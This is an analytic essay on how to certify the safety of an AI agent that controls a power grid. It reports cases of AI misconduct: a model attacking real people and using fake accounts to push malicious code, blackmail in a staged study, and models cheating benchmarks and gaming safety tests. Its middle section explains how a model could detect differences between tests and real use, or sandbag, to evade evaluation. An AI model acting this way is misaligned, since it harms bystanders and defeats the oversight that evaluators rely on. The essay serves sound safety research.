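Some researchers doubt that such experiments reveal much about real behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. Those researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied on anecdotes, and lacked a theory of what they were testing. The paper warns against repeating these mistakes with AI. A model that writes a blackmail letter in a contrived office drama may be continuing the story the way such stories usually go.

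A model's account of what it would do in an emergency may be a poor guide to how it would act, although asking is easier than running a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, placed Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, in simulated versions of a hacking exercise. It often attacked people outside the exercise, even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

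The same investigation supports taking staged behaviour seriously, because its simulations reproduced behaviour from a real incident. In a July 2026 test, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve harmful code.

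When Järviniemi and colleagues repeated the exercise in simulation, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. They found similar results in models from other developers. A model can also think a situation is fake when it is real, so that belief is a poor excuse for bad behaviour in a test. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right. In a control room, an agent that mistakes a real emergency for an exercise might try a risky switching sequence just to see what happens.

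That argument does not let us treat a test result as a real-world rate, because tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In an OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared agents in safety tests with agents in real use. In both settings, the agents came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks and had to decide how to respond. All six models succeeded less often in the tests than in comparable real work. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken view of the test's purpose.

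Bad behaviour in a simulated emergency is therefore a good reason to withhold a certificate until someone can explain it, even though nobody can use it to estimate failures per year. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. After the hacking incident, newer Claude models did better than Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, and XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised the test. A certificate could rely on the improvement only if it came from better training.

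### Discounting the tests that the agent recognised

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it, has become very common. In the pre-release tests that AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

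Suppose the grid agent suspects a test in 96% of its 60,000 simulated emergencies and makes no catastrophic error in any of them. A very cautious assessor could discard every run in which it was suspicious. That leaves 2,400 runs and a bound of 3/2,400, or 1.25×10⁻³, which is 25 times too weak.

Testers could make up the lost numbers with more runs. Because only 4% of runs raise no suspicion, collecting 60,000 of them would take 1.5 million runs in total, or about three and a half months for the hundred copies. But the runs that raise no suspicion may not be typical. If they are mostly the mildest emergencies, extra runs will mainly add more of those, and the bound will improve without covering severe emergencies.

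Testers may not know which runs to discard, because a model can suspect it is being tested without writing that down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solves competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. The best earlier model in the tests managed problems that would take about six minutes. A model that can do that much unwritten reasoning could easily notice a test without mentioning it.

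However, a model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness from *evaluation invariance*, the degree to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. An invariant model's results would still count fully as evidence even if it suspected a test every time. People often behave like this. A pilot in a flight simulator knows that the aircraft is not real but may still fly as carefully as usual.

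Anthropic tried to identify the cases in which Mythos 5.2's suspicion of being tested affected its choices. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activations, and a judge then scored how far awareness of the test had shaped a substantive choice. cheema reports that 43% of the transcripts in Anthropic's behavioural audit reached the threshold, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. If the assessor discarded 43% of the grid agent's runs instead of 96%, 34,200 would remain and the bound would be 8.8×10⁻⁵, less than twice the limit. The 43% and 96% come from different tests, so the comparison is only an illustration. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether awareness of the test made these choices better or worse, or by how much, which an assessor would need to know.

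The missing quantity can go into the calculation directly. Let s be the share of test runs in which the agent suspects a test, and let k be how many times more likely it is to fail when it does not. If it suspects nothing in real emergencies, then after n clean runs, with 95% confidence,

failure rate in real emergencies ≤ (3/n) · k / [s + (1 − s) · k]

The denominator accounts for the higher chance of exposing a failure in the few runs where the model suspected nothing. The results below use s = 96% and a limit of 5×10⁻⁵.

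| How many times more likely a failure is without suspicion (k) | Bound after 60,000 clean runs | Clean runs needed to meet the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (suspicion makes no difference) | 5×10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| 2 | 9.6×10⁻⁵ | 115,000 |
| 5 | 2.2×10⁻⁴ | 260,000 |
| 20 | 5.7×10⁻⁴ | 680,000 |
| No known upper limit | 1.25×10⁻³ | 1,500,000 |

Discarding every suspicious run amounts to assuming that the last row of the table is correct. If the testers could show that k is at most 5, eighteen days of simulation would be enough.

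The formula also assumes that the agent never suspects a test in a real emergency, which may be wrong. If it met 60,000 simulated emergencies and 20 real ones over ten years, 99.97% of its emergencies would be tests. An agent that knew this would have good reason to suspect a test every time, no matter how realistic the simulator was. If it also suspects a test in 96% of real emergencies, and for the same reasons as in the simulator, its simulator record needs no discount. The only remaining concern, raised by the hacking exercise, is that an agent that expects a drill may be careless with a real grid.

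### Measuring whether suspicion changes behaviour

The natural way to estimate k is with a randomised experiment. Testers run the same emergencies with and without a cue that suggests the situation is a test, adding the cue to a random half of the runs, and compare the failure rates.

Results so far differ a great deal between models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with and without an opening line identifying the task as a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating from 34% of runs to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2 (k ≈ 5), but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (k ≈ 1.1). The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. It still suggests that a k measured on one version of a model may be useless for the next.

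Without the extra line, Fable 5.2 also did far better than other models on a set of such traps, cheating in about 10% of runs compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it exploited the loopholes that an ordinary programming task happened to have in its scoring. In peralice's judgment, Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5, and has improved mainly on traps it can recognise.

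Hsu and Arnesen, by contrast, found that telling agents they were in an evaluation made no significant difference to their success rate. Telling them what the evaluation was meant to measure changed the rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. This could explain why a general suspicion often has little effect, since a model that suspects a test but misunderstands its purpose can't identify the behaviour that would score well. For the grid agent, it would be sensible to vary what a test appears to measure as well as whether it appears to be a test. An agent that thought it was being assessed on speed might skip a safety check that it would otherwise make.

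Sorting runs by what the model writes about its situation gives weaker evidence. In the *Agentic Misalignment* study, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in an evaluation. These rates appear to give a k of more than 8, but the model's own statements determined which group each run fell into. Another difference between runs, such as how far the model's reasoning had already moved towards blackmail, could have influenced both what it wrote about the situation and what it did.

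If the grid agent makes a catastrophic error once in 20,000 emergencies, comparing the rates of such errors with and without a cue would take hundreds of thousands of runs, and possibly millions. Testers would have to measure a more common mistake instead, such as skipping a required check. If the agent skips the check in 1% of runs with the cue and 2% without, about 2,300 runs of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. Applying that result to catastrophic errors means assuming that suspicion affects them no more strongly than it affects skipped checks, which nobody has established.

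Adding a cue also tests only the effect of increasing suspicion. If the agent is already suspicious in 96% of runs, an announcement can hardly increase its suspicion, so finding no difference would mean little. The testers need runs in which the agent is less suspicious than usual. They could replay recordings of real disturbances, or they could shift the model's internal activations away from patterns associated with tests, using the kind of steering that Angell and colleagues applied to harmful requests. Steering may also alter other behaviour, so a control group would need a shift of similar size in an unrelated direction.

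For routine work, the operator can compare a model's test results with logs of its real use, much as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring in deployment among the company's methods, along with fixed tests and attempts by auditors to provoke bad behaviour. There are too few real emergencies to make the same comparison for them.

### If the agent is trying to pass

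So far, this section has treated suspicion as a measurement error to correct for. The problem changes if a model has a goal its developers did not intend and behaves well in tests to get deployed. Game theorists study similar situations as *inspection games*, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides when to check. Arms-control inspections are the classic example.

Let t be the probability, as the model sees it, that the current emergency is a test. If it misbehaves in a real emergency, it gains G. If it misbehaves in a test, the developers retrain or withdraw it, and it loses L. It then does better by misbehaving only if

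(1 − t) · G > t · L, which means G/L > t/(1 − t)

If tests and real emergencies look identical to a model, the probability t it assigns to being in a test is the same in both. With 60,000 simulated emergencies for every 20 real ones, t/(1 − t) is 3,000, so the model expects to benefit from misbehaving only if the gain in a real emergency is more than 3,000 times the loss in a test. The model also behaves the same way in both settings, so the tests correctly measure its real behaviour.

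Now suppose that real measurements contain a noise pattern that the simulator never produces. When the model sees this pattern, t drops to zero, and the model can misbehave without risk. Such a model would pass all 60,000 tests and fail in its first real emergency. Its test record would be identical to that of a perfectly safe model, and running more tests of the same kind would never distinguish the two.

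Evidence that the agent can't tell simulated emergencies from real ones is therefore more useful than further simulated runs without failures. AISI's experiment, in which models tried to distinguish real work from simulated work, provides such evidence. A slight ability to tell them apart need not invalidate the simulated results. If the agent's best clue is nine times more common in real emergencies than in simulated ones, seeing it lowers the odds that the agent is in a test from 3,000 to one to about 333 to one. A clue that appears in a few real emergencies but never in the simulator is a much bigger problem, and it would be easy to miss in an average discrimination score. A model that was trying to pass could also deliberately do badly on the discrimination test.

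If all the tests take place before deployment, the agent may work out from the date or the news that they are over. The operator could keep running drills after deployment at unpredictable times, with the agent's commands going to a simulator. With one drill a week and two real emergencies a year, t, the chance that an apparent emergency is a test, is about 96%. Misbehaviour is then worthwhile for the agent only if the gain is more than 26 times the loss. The gain could be that large if a single success would put the agent permanently beyond correction. AISI acknowledges that its own tests might miss a model that sabotages work only when it is confident of success.

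This analysis is useful even to readers who don't believe the grid agent is plotting anything. Most of its errors would be unintentional, such as misreading an alarm, and incentives don't affect those. But if the assessor cannot rule out a strategic model, the calculation shows which assumption a clean record depends on. That assumption concerns the simulator as much as the agent.

Assessors can also gather evidence without a simulator by running the agent alongside staff in real emergencies, with live data but its commands disconnected. If 1,000 operators did this for a year, they would collect about 2,000 emergencies. If those emergencies were independent and the agent had no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 1.5×10⁻³, close to the 1.25×10⁻³ that remains after discarding every suspicious simulator run. The method works best for the agent's first decision, because once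 the staff do something different, the assessor can no longer observe what the agent's plan would have led to and needs a simulator to work it out.

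## What do mathematical guarantees for language models cover?

A test result describes the runs in the test, and a confidence bound extends it to similar runs. Some researchers try to prove limits that also cover outputs nobody has seen. Their guarantees differ mainly in which prompts they apply to.

| Prompts covered | What the guarantee states | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | The probability of a harmful answer lies between two numbers | Access to the model's token probabilities |
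| A distribution of prompts | The average failure rate is below a limit, at a stated confidence | Future prompts come from the same distribution as the sampled ones |
| Every possible prompt | A particular answer never has more than a stated probability | A second model that very rarely writes that answer |

All of these guarantees also depend on the judge, because they bound how often the judge would flag an answer rather than how often an answer would do harm.

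### Adding up the answers to one prompt

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that calculates guaranteed bounds on the probability of a harmful answer to a single prompt. The program treats the possible answers as a tree, in which each branch is the beginning of an answer and splits into one new branch for every possible next token. Running the model once on a branch gives the probabilities of all those tokens.

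In one example, a user asks a model to list the files in a directory, and the model replies with a command for the computer to run. The judge rejects any reply that contains "rm" (which deletes files), "chmod" (which changes who may use them) or the path to the file of user accounts. On its first run, the model gives "ls" a probability of 60%, "echo" 15%, "rm" 12%, "chmod" 5%, "cat" 5% and an empty reply 3%.

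The program then repeatedly takes the most probable unresolved branch. If the reply is unfinished, the program runs the model again to get the continuations. If the reply is complete, the judge classifies it. The branch "ls" comes first and splits into "ls -la" with 36%, the finished reply "ls" with 18% and "ls -R" with 6%. The program stops when every unresolved branch has a probability below a chosen tolerance, here 8%.

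By then it has run the model eight times. Acceptable replies account for 58% of the probability, a command that deletes a home directory accounts for 9%, and 33% is unresolved. The probability of a forbidden reply is therefore between 9% and 42%. If the judge can also reject unfinished replies, "rm" and "chmod" count as failures immediately, which raises the lower limit to 17% and saves three runs.

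These limits need no confidence level, because the program adds up probabilities instead of estimating them from a sample. In practice, the limits are slightly less firm because the probabilities a server reports vary a little between runs. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the same verification, 3 to 6 of 300 prompts changed category.

The unresolved share is a bigger problem. For code completions of up to 32 tokens by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a tolerance of 1% took about 220 model runs per prompt and left 39% of the probability unresolved on average. A tolerance of 0.1% took 1,160 runs and left 25%, and a tolerance of 0.01% took 6,100 runs and left 15%. If that trend continued, reducing the unresolved share to the grid agent's emergency limit of 5×10⁻⁵ would take about 10¹⁶ runs. Sampling 60,000 answers of the same length takes fewer than two million runs, and if none of them fails,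 the operator can be 95% confident that the probability of failure is below that limit.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that expands one branch at a time can reach a given tolerance in fewer runs than theirs, so a better search would not help much. Narrowing the model's choices helps more. When Qwen3-4B always took its most probable token, the program needed about 27 runs per prompt and left nothing unresolved.

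The method is more useful for proving that a prompt is dangerous, because a few probable bad answers are enough to prove it. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the chance of a violation is above 10%. On a test of toxic language, their program certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a verifier that sampled answers, with fewer model runs. The prompts it certified as safe may still fail up to 10% of the time, which is 2,000 times the grid agent's emergency limit.

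### A lower limit on harm

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, published in July 2026, describes a way to search the same tree specifically for harmful answers. The researchers first collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt. They then take the difference between the model's average internal activations on the two sets, which gives a direction associated with harm. Their program favours branches that are fairly probable and whose activations point in that direction. Whenever the judge finds that a partial answer is already harmful, the program adds that partial answer's probability to a running total.

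This total can only rise, and the true probability of harm is at least this high. The guidance from the activations is not guaranteed to be good, but poor guidance only leaves the total lower than it could have been.

The limits are very loose. When Llama-3.2-3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, the search, with a budget of 1,000 tokens, gave a lower limit of 4×10⁻⁷ on the probability of a harmful answer. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers and gave an upper limit of about 5%. For a similar request to Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, the lower and upper limits were 3×10⁻¹⁴ and 28%.

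An authority could use such a lower limit to reject a system, but never to approve one. Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of the search and gave it the same budget as BEAVER. On 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B, their version certified 20 as risky, while BEAVER certified 47. It could not certify any as safe, because it provides no upper limit on harm.

### From one prompt to many

To extend their results beyond single prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues randomly sample prompts from a chosen distribution, run BEAVER on each, and count how many it certifies as risky. BEAVER calculates the result for each prompt, but generalizing from the sample to the distribution requires ordinary statistical inference, with a confidence level.

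One of their tests, on privacy, asked a model to complete an email address from the archive of Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose emails became public. The prompts also pressed the model to comply, for example by telling it not to leave the address out. A prompt counted as risky if the model had more than a 10% chance of writing any of 3,294 listed addresses. BEAVER certified 145 to 162 of 300 prompts as risky for each of five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompt distribution was therefore risky for every model.

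The paper's introduction applies the 42% figure to all three tasks, but it is correct only for privacy. The figure is 27% for insecure code. It is 14% for toxicity, because Qwen3-4B did much better there than most of the other models. The privacy prompts are all variations on one invented scenario, in which the model helps to repair a damaged database. The 42% figure shows that these models leak addresses easily under that kind of pressure, but an operator cannot use it to estimate how often ordinary users would see a leak.

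Small samples of prompts leave wide margins of error. With 50 random jailbreaks, which are texts written to get round a model's safety training, *Lumos* could show only that Qwen3-4B answered one request safely between 79% and 100% of the time.

Models that reason before they answer add another source of randomness, and their reasoning is too long for anyone to list every possible version. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 pieces of reasoning for each of ten prompts and ran BEAVER only on the final answers. In one model, 49% of the samples that contained apparently secure code led to answers that BEAVER certified as risky. In the cases the researchers inspected, the code in the reasoning stopped just before the insecure line. For an agent that reasons at length during an emergency, a limit on its final command would depend on the reasoning that preceded it.

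### Limits that hold for every prompt

A guarantee that covers every prompt would be much more valuable in an emergency nobody has anticipated. Emde, Paren and colleagues obtain one in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) by pairing the main model with a small *guide model*. They train the guide only on text from the intended domain, such as answers to medical questions, and never give it the user's prompt.

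The main model proposes an answer, and the software compares the probabilities that the two models give it. If the main model's probability is too many times higher than the guide's, the software rejects the answer and asks for another. After T rejections it declines the request. For an answer y of N tokens,

probability of y, whatever the prompt ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

Here G(y) is the guide's probability for the answer y, N is the number of tokens in y, and k sets how large the ratio between the models may be. The software accepts y only if the main model's probability for it is at most 2^(kN) · G(y), so each attempt produces y with at most that probability, and T attempts produce it with at most T times that probability. An attacker's prompt cannot change G(y). If the guide gives a ten-token answer a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, k is 1 and the software makes one attempt, no prompt can raise the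 probability of that answer above about 10⁻¹².

The limit applies to each response separately. Emde and colleagues suggest, for example, a limit of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one bad response a year. If a million different responses were bad, each with that limit, their combined probability could still be as high as one in a thousand. Adding up the limits would bound this total, but for most kinds of harm nobody can list every bad response, so the researchers check the limit on a sample.

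The method also works best when bad answers are unlike the text the guide was trained on. A guide trained on medical text gives a low probability to advice on tax fraud. But a guide trained on switching orders would give a wrong order about the same probability as a right one, because the two can differ by a single line number.

### Conformal risk control

Guarantees for a distribution of prompts are easier to obtain if the system may decline some requests. *Conformal risk control* gives a method for choosing which ones. The method requires a score for how reliable each answer seems, such as how often the model repeats the answer when asked again, and a set of past requests with known correct answers.

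Suppose the grid operator wants at most 10% of the agent's alarm summaries to contain an error. Staff check its summaries of 1,000 logged alarms, and the operator considers three cut-offs for the score. For each cut-off it calculates

upper bound = observed error rate + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of requests answered and δ, here 10%, is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong.

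| Answer only if the score is at least | Requests answered | Summaries with errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 4 | 1% | 7.1% |
| 0.8 | 600 | 18 | 3% | 8.0% |
| 0.7 | 800 | 48 | 6% | 10.3% |

The operator starts at the strictest cut-off and moves down until the upper bound exceeds 10%, then chooses the last cut-off that met the limit, 0.8. The agent then answers 60% of requests and staff handle the rest. If future alarms come from the same distribution as the logged ones, the operator can be 90% confident that the error rate among the agent's answers is at most 10%.

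Trying several cut-offs does not weaken this guarantee. The operator can end up with an unsafe cut-off only by accepting the first unsafe one it tries, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

The method makes no assumption about how the model works or what the distribution looks like, but it does not reduce the amount of data required. To certify a failure rate of 5×10⁻⁵ at 90% confidence, the operator would still need about 46,000 answered emergencies with no failures.

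There is also a limit on what declining requests can achieve. Suppose a model gets a share μ of all requests wrong, and the operator accepts an error rate of at most α among the answers. In June 2026, Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, showed that when μ is larger than α,

share of requests declined ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

To see why, let p be the share of requests that the system answers. Errors among the answers make up at most αp of all requests. Declined requests that would have gone wrong make up at most another 1 − p. So μ is at most αp + (1 − p), which rearranges to the formula.

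A 72-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 24% when it extracted names from news text. To reduce that rate to 10%, it must decline at least 15.6% of requests. A 3-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 42% and must decline at least 35.6% to reach the same target. More data cannot lower these minimum decline rates, and achieving them requires a score that ranks the answers perfectly. At targets of 20% or stricter, the methods Kotte tested could certify only 51 to 80 of 716 combinations of model, task, score and target.

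If the grid agent fails in 1% of emergencies, the formula would in principle let it meet its limit by declining about 1% of them, provided those included 99.5% of the failures. In Kotte's tests, however, the best score ranked a correct answer above a wrong one only about 82% of the time, so the agent would probably have to decline a large share of all emergencies. Staff would then have to take over with minutes to act.

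The guarantee also fails when the requests change. Kotte calibrated models on one dataset and used them on another, and the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the cut-off during use did not help. A stricter monitor never exceeded the target in the same 16 cases and still answered 65% to 97% of requests in easier settings, but it needed to be given the correct answer to every request, including those it declined. A grid operator could have staff check the unused answers for routine work, but two emergencies a year would give the monitor almost nothing to learn from.

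### Certified filters and judges

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) applies conformal methods while the model is writing an answer. Each time the model finishes a claim, roughly a sentence, a separate guard model scores the text. If the score is too bad, the software deletes the claim and the model writes it again. The researchers use a set of test prompts to find settings that keep the average risk below a chosen level.

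In tests on Llama models with 8 and 13 billion parameters, every setting certified for a risk of 10% stayed below that level. The process took under five seconds per answer, compared with over forty for writing ten complete answers and keeping the safest. But the risk here is the guard's own estimate that the text is unsafe, so a dangerous plan the guard does not recognise counts as safe in both the tests and the certificate. For an agent, the check would also have to come before each command is sent, because the software cannot undo a switching operation as it can delete text.

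*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, November 2026) presents a way to certify the judge itself. The judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions for deciding which inputs or outputs to block. The simpler of the paper's two procedures generates 20 versions of the instructions and tests each on attacks that were not used to write them. It keeps the versions whose missed-attack rate is below a limit at 90% confidence, then chooses the one that least often blocks harmless material. The second procedure uses the test results to write better versions, but restricts which information from those results it can use so that the statistics stay valid.

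In prompt injection, attackers hide commands in text that a model reads. The second procedure found certifiable instructions in all twelve prompt-injection settings, while the simpler procedure found them in eight. With GPT-5.4 mini as the judge and a limit of 10%, the chosen instructions missed 1% of attacks on one dataset but blocked 22% of harmless inputs.

Jawad and colleagues used limits of 10% to 30%, far looser than the grid agent needs. Stricter limits would mainly require more examples. To certify one of 20 versions at 10%, the simpler procedure needs about 51 attacks with none missed, and at 0.1% it needs about 5,300. Making the examples representative is harder. The certificate does not cover new kinds of attack or attackers who adapt to the judge. When the researchers let attackers make up to 100 attempts, the strictest instructions still missed at most 7% of attacks, while two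 sets of instructions written without a risk limit missed about 80%. This test result is encouraging, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Everything above concerns what a model writes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components for guaranteeing what an AI system does to the world. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including any uncertainty about those effects. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a firm limit on the probability that it doesn't, in a form anyone can check.

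For the grid agent, the world model would consist of the power-flow equations and a model of the equipment that disconnects faulty lines. The specification might require every line to stay below its temperature limit and every voltage to stay within a set range. Before the agent carried out a switching plan, the verifier would have to show that the plan met these requirements in every state of the grid consistent with the measurements. It could do this without examining the language model.

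Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests cannot give enough confidence in very capable systems, partly because a system might recognise the test. They compare the state of AI with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

Harm is much harder to define than an overloaded line. An assistant can harm people by giving misleading advice, by leaving out a warning or by helping one person at another's expense. No formula covers all of these, so a proof would show only that the system satisfies an incomplete rule. Dalrymple and colleagues list the gap between what people specify and what they intend among the main reasons to worry about advanced AI.

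They reply that researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm and causation, and that engineers can often define harm for one particular context even if no general definition works. A system could also be required to satisfy several specifications at once, or a range of them weighted by plausibility. This is a good answer for power lines and voltages, where engineers already work to numerical limits. It is much weaker for a general assistant, because several specifications give little protection if they all leave out the same kind of harm.

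The world model can also be wrong. Grid engineers often use simplified equations that treat voltages as constant. Even a correct proof based on those equations could not have ruled out the overvoltage that blacked out Spain and Portugal in 2025. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to make a world model safe, since errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or how the system carries out its actions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model and a simpler symbolic version of it together, so that a verifier can analyse the symbolic version and measure how far it departs from the predictive one. That would control the error between the two versions, but not the error between the predictive model and the real grid.

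AI systems that write proofs would mainly reduce the work of verification. A small, trusted program can check a proof even if an untrusted AI wrote it. The check would confirm that the plan meets the specification within the world model. People would still have to decide whether the specification and the world model were good enough.

### A short list of forbidden commands

These guarantees would be far stronger for the grid agent if "harmful" meant a short list of commands. Suppose each command pairs one of five actions with one of 2,000 pieces of equipment, and the software discards any token that does not fit this format. Of the 10,000 possible commands, the operator forbids 200, such as switching off the equipment that disconnects faulty lines.

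BEAVER could then resolve the whole tree. If no command is longer than four tokens, this would take at most about 40,000 runs of the model and give the exact probability of a forbidden command, but only for one prompt and one piece of reasoning.

The guide-model method could cover every situation. If it limited each forbidden command to a probability of 10⁻⁹, the probability of issuing any of the 200 would be at most 2×10⁻⁷ per call to the model. Over an emergency with 200 calls, that probability would be at most 4×10⁻⁵, just within the limit of 5×10⁻⁵. This bound would hold even in emergencies that no simulator had produced, and whether or not the model treated the situation as a test.

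The guide does not have to be a language model. It could be a table that gives every forbidden command a probability of zero, which would make the limit zero as well. Such a table is an ordinary filter, which engineers could write in a few lines of conventional code and prove correct. Most of the mathematics is therefore unnecessary when the list of forbidden commands is short enough for the mathematics to be easy.

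Most dangerous switching orders would not be on such a list, because the danger depends on the state of the grid. Disconnecting a line is normally routine but may cause a blackout if the line next to it has just failed. Two commands can also be safe separately but dangerous together, and 2,000 pieces of equipment form almost two million pairs. An agent would also comply with the rule if it sent no commands while the grid collapsed. To cover these cases, the specification would have to refer to voltages, line loads and time limits, and the guarantee would again depend on how well a world model predicts them.

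## Can training secure good behaviour in situations the model has never met?

Nobody can list every dangerous switching order, so the developer of a grid agent would also try to train the model to avoid them. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers in many small steps to reduce an average:

average loss = Σ T(x) · L(x)

Here T(x) is the share of example x in the training data, and L(x) measures how bad the model's output is on that example. Improving on common examples quickly lowers the average, so training is very good at making ordinary failures rarer. A situation missing from the data has a T(x) of zero, so the model's behaviour there depends on what it happened to learn from other examples.

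If the developer trained on the operator's logs unchanged, emergencies would account for about two millionths of the data. The developer could add thousands of simulated emergencies, but several rules may fit them all. Suppose voltages fall in every training emergency and the right response is to connect capacitors, which raise the voltage. An agent that learned to connect capacitors whenever voltages are abnormal would get the same perfect training score as one that understood voltage control, but it would raise the voltage further in an overvoltage emergency like the one in Spain and Portugal.

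Training also ends up with too few failures to learn from. Reinforcement learning has the model attempt tasks, then makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. It can penalise a failure only when the model produces one, which happens once in 20,000 attempts at the grid agent's emergency limit of 5×10⁻⁵.

Engineers usually support the claim that something cannot happen by explaining what prevents it. In a substation, for example, a mechanical interlock can block the switch that earths a line until staff have disconnected the line from the grid. That explanation also applies in emergencies nobody has thought of, and an inspector can check that the interlock is intact. If a developer says only "We trained against it", the inspector learns what the developer did and perhaps how the model then performed on similar cases, but has no mechanism to examine. The developer's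 claim is therefore much weaker evidence about new cases.

Some situations are also too dangerous to practise in. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) uses "dangerous inputs" for contexts where an AI system could succeed in going rogue. Good behaviour there has to carry over from safer contexts. The same is true for an agent with live control of a power grid in a real emergency, even if it has no bad intentions.

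### Training on failures that attackers find

*Adversarial training* tries to fill gaps in the data by searching for inputs on which a model fails and training on them. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how reliable this could make a system. Their system had to add one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt without introducing a new physical injury. One model wrote possible sentences, and a second model, the classifier, rejected any that seemed too likely to contain an injury. The researchers counted any injury the classifier missed as a catastrophe.

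The researchers attacked the classifier in three rounds and trained it on the results. Contractors first wrote misleading examples by hand, then GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, paraphrased them. In the last round, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. Contractors needed an average of 20 minutes by hand, or 13 with the tool, to find an injury that the original classifier missed. After all three rounds of training, they needed 44 minutes by hand, or 26 with the tool.

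During these rounds, contractors could submit an example once the classifier scored it below 5%. For the tests on ordinary stories, the researchers used a much stricter threshold and rejected any sentence that scored above about 0.2%. This threshold also rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but it hardly affected the quality of the stories because the first model could write another sentence.

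The three rounds of training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. The test set had 100,033 examples, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original and final classifiers each missed two of those injuries. Two misses are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the training could have halved the miss rate without a visible change in the results. Detecting such a change would have required tens of thousands of injuries, and therefore a million or more labelled examples.

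Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the training made the classifier more robust to attacks like those it had trained on but did not eliminate failures. They called for stronger attacks and better ways to measure very low failure rates. Four months later, writing as dmz (2022) in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Ziegler was more critical, saying that the project "fell well short" of its original aim, a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell. A colleague had used the tool to find a blatant failure in about 40 minutes, an example in which a character's eyes explode and he dies.

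dmz suspected that much of the improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the attackers' style. The contractors had mostly submitted borderline cases and reused a few tricks, and the researchers had updated the model only once while collecting examples with the tool. More frequent updates might have forced the contractors to find new kinds of failure. A grid agent trained on one team's invented emergencies could likewise learn to be careful when an emergency reads like that team's work.

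dmz also thought that the task was a poor model of the catastrophes that worried the team most. The classifier failed when it misunderstood a story, but hacking a data centre takes skill, and a model capable of it can avoid the catastrophe by not doing it. Training may therefore prevent deliberate sabotage more easily than honest mistakes. A grid agent needs protection from both.

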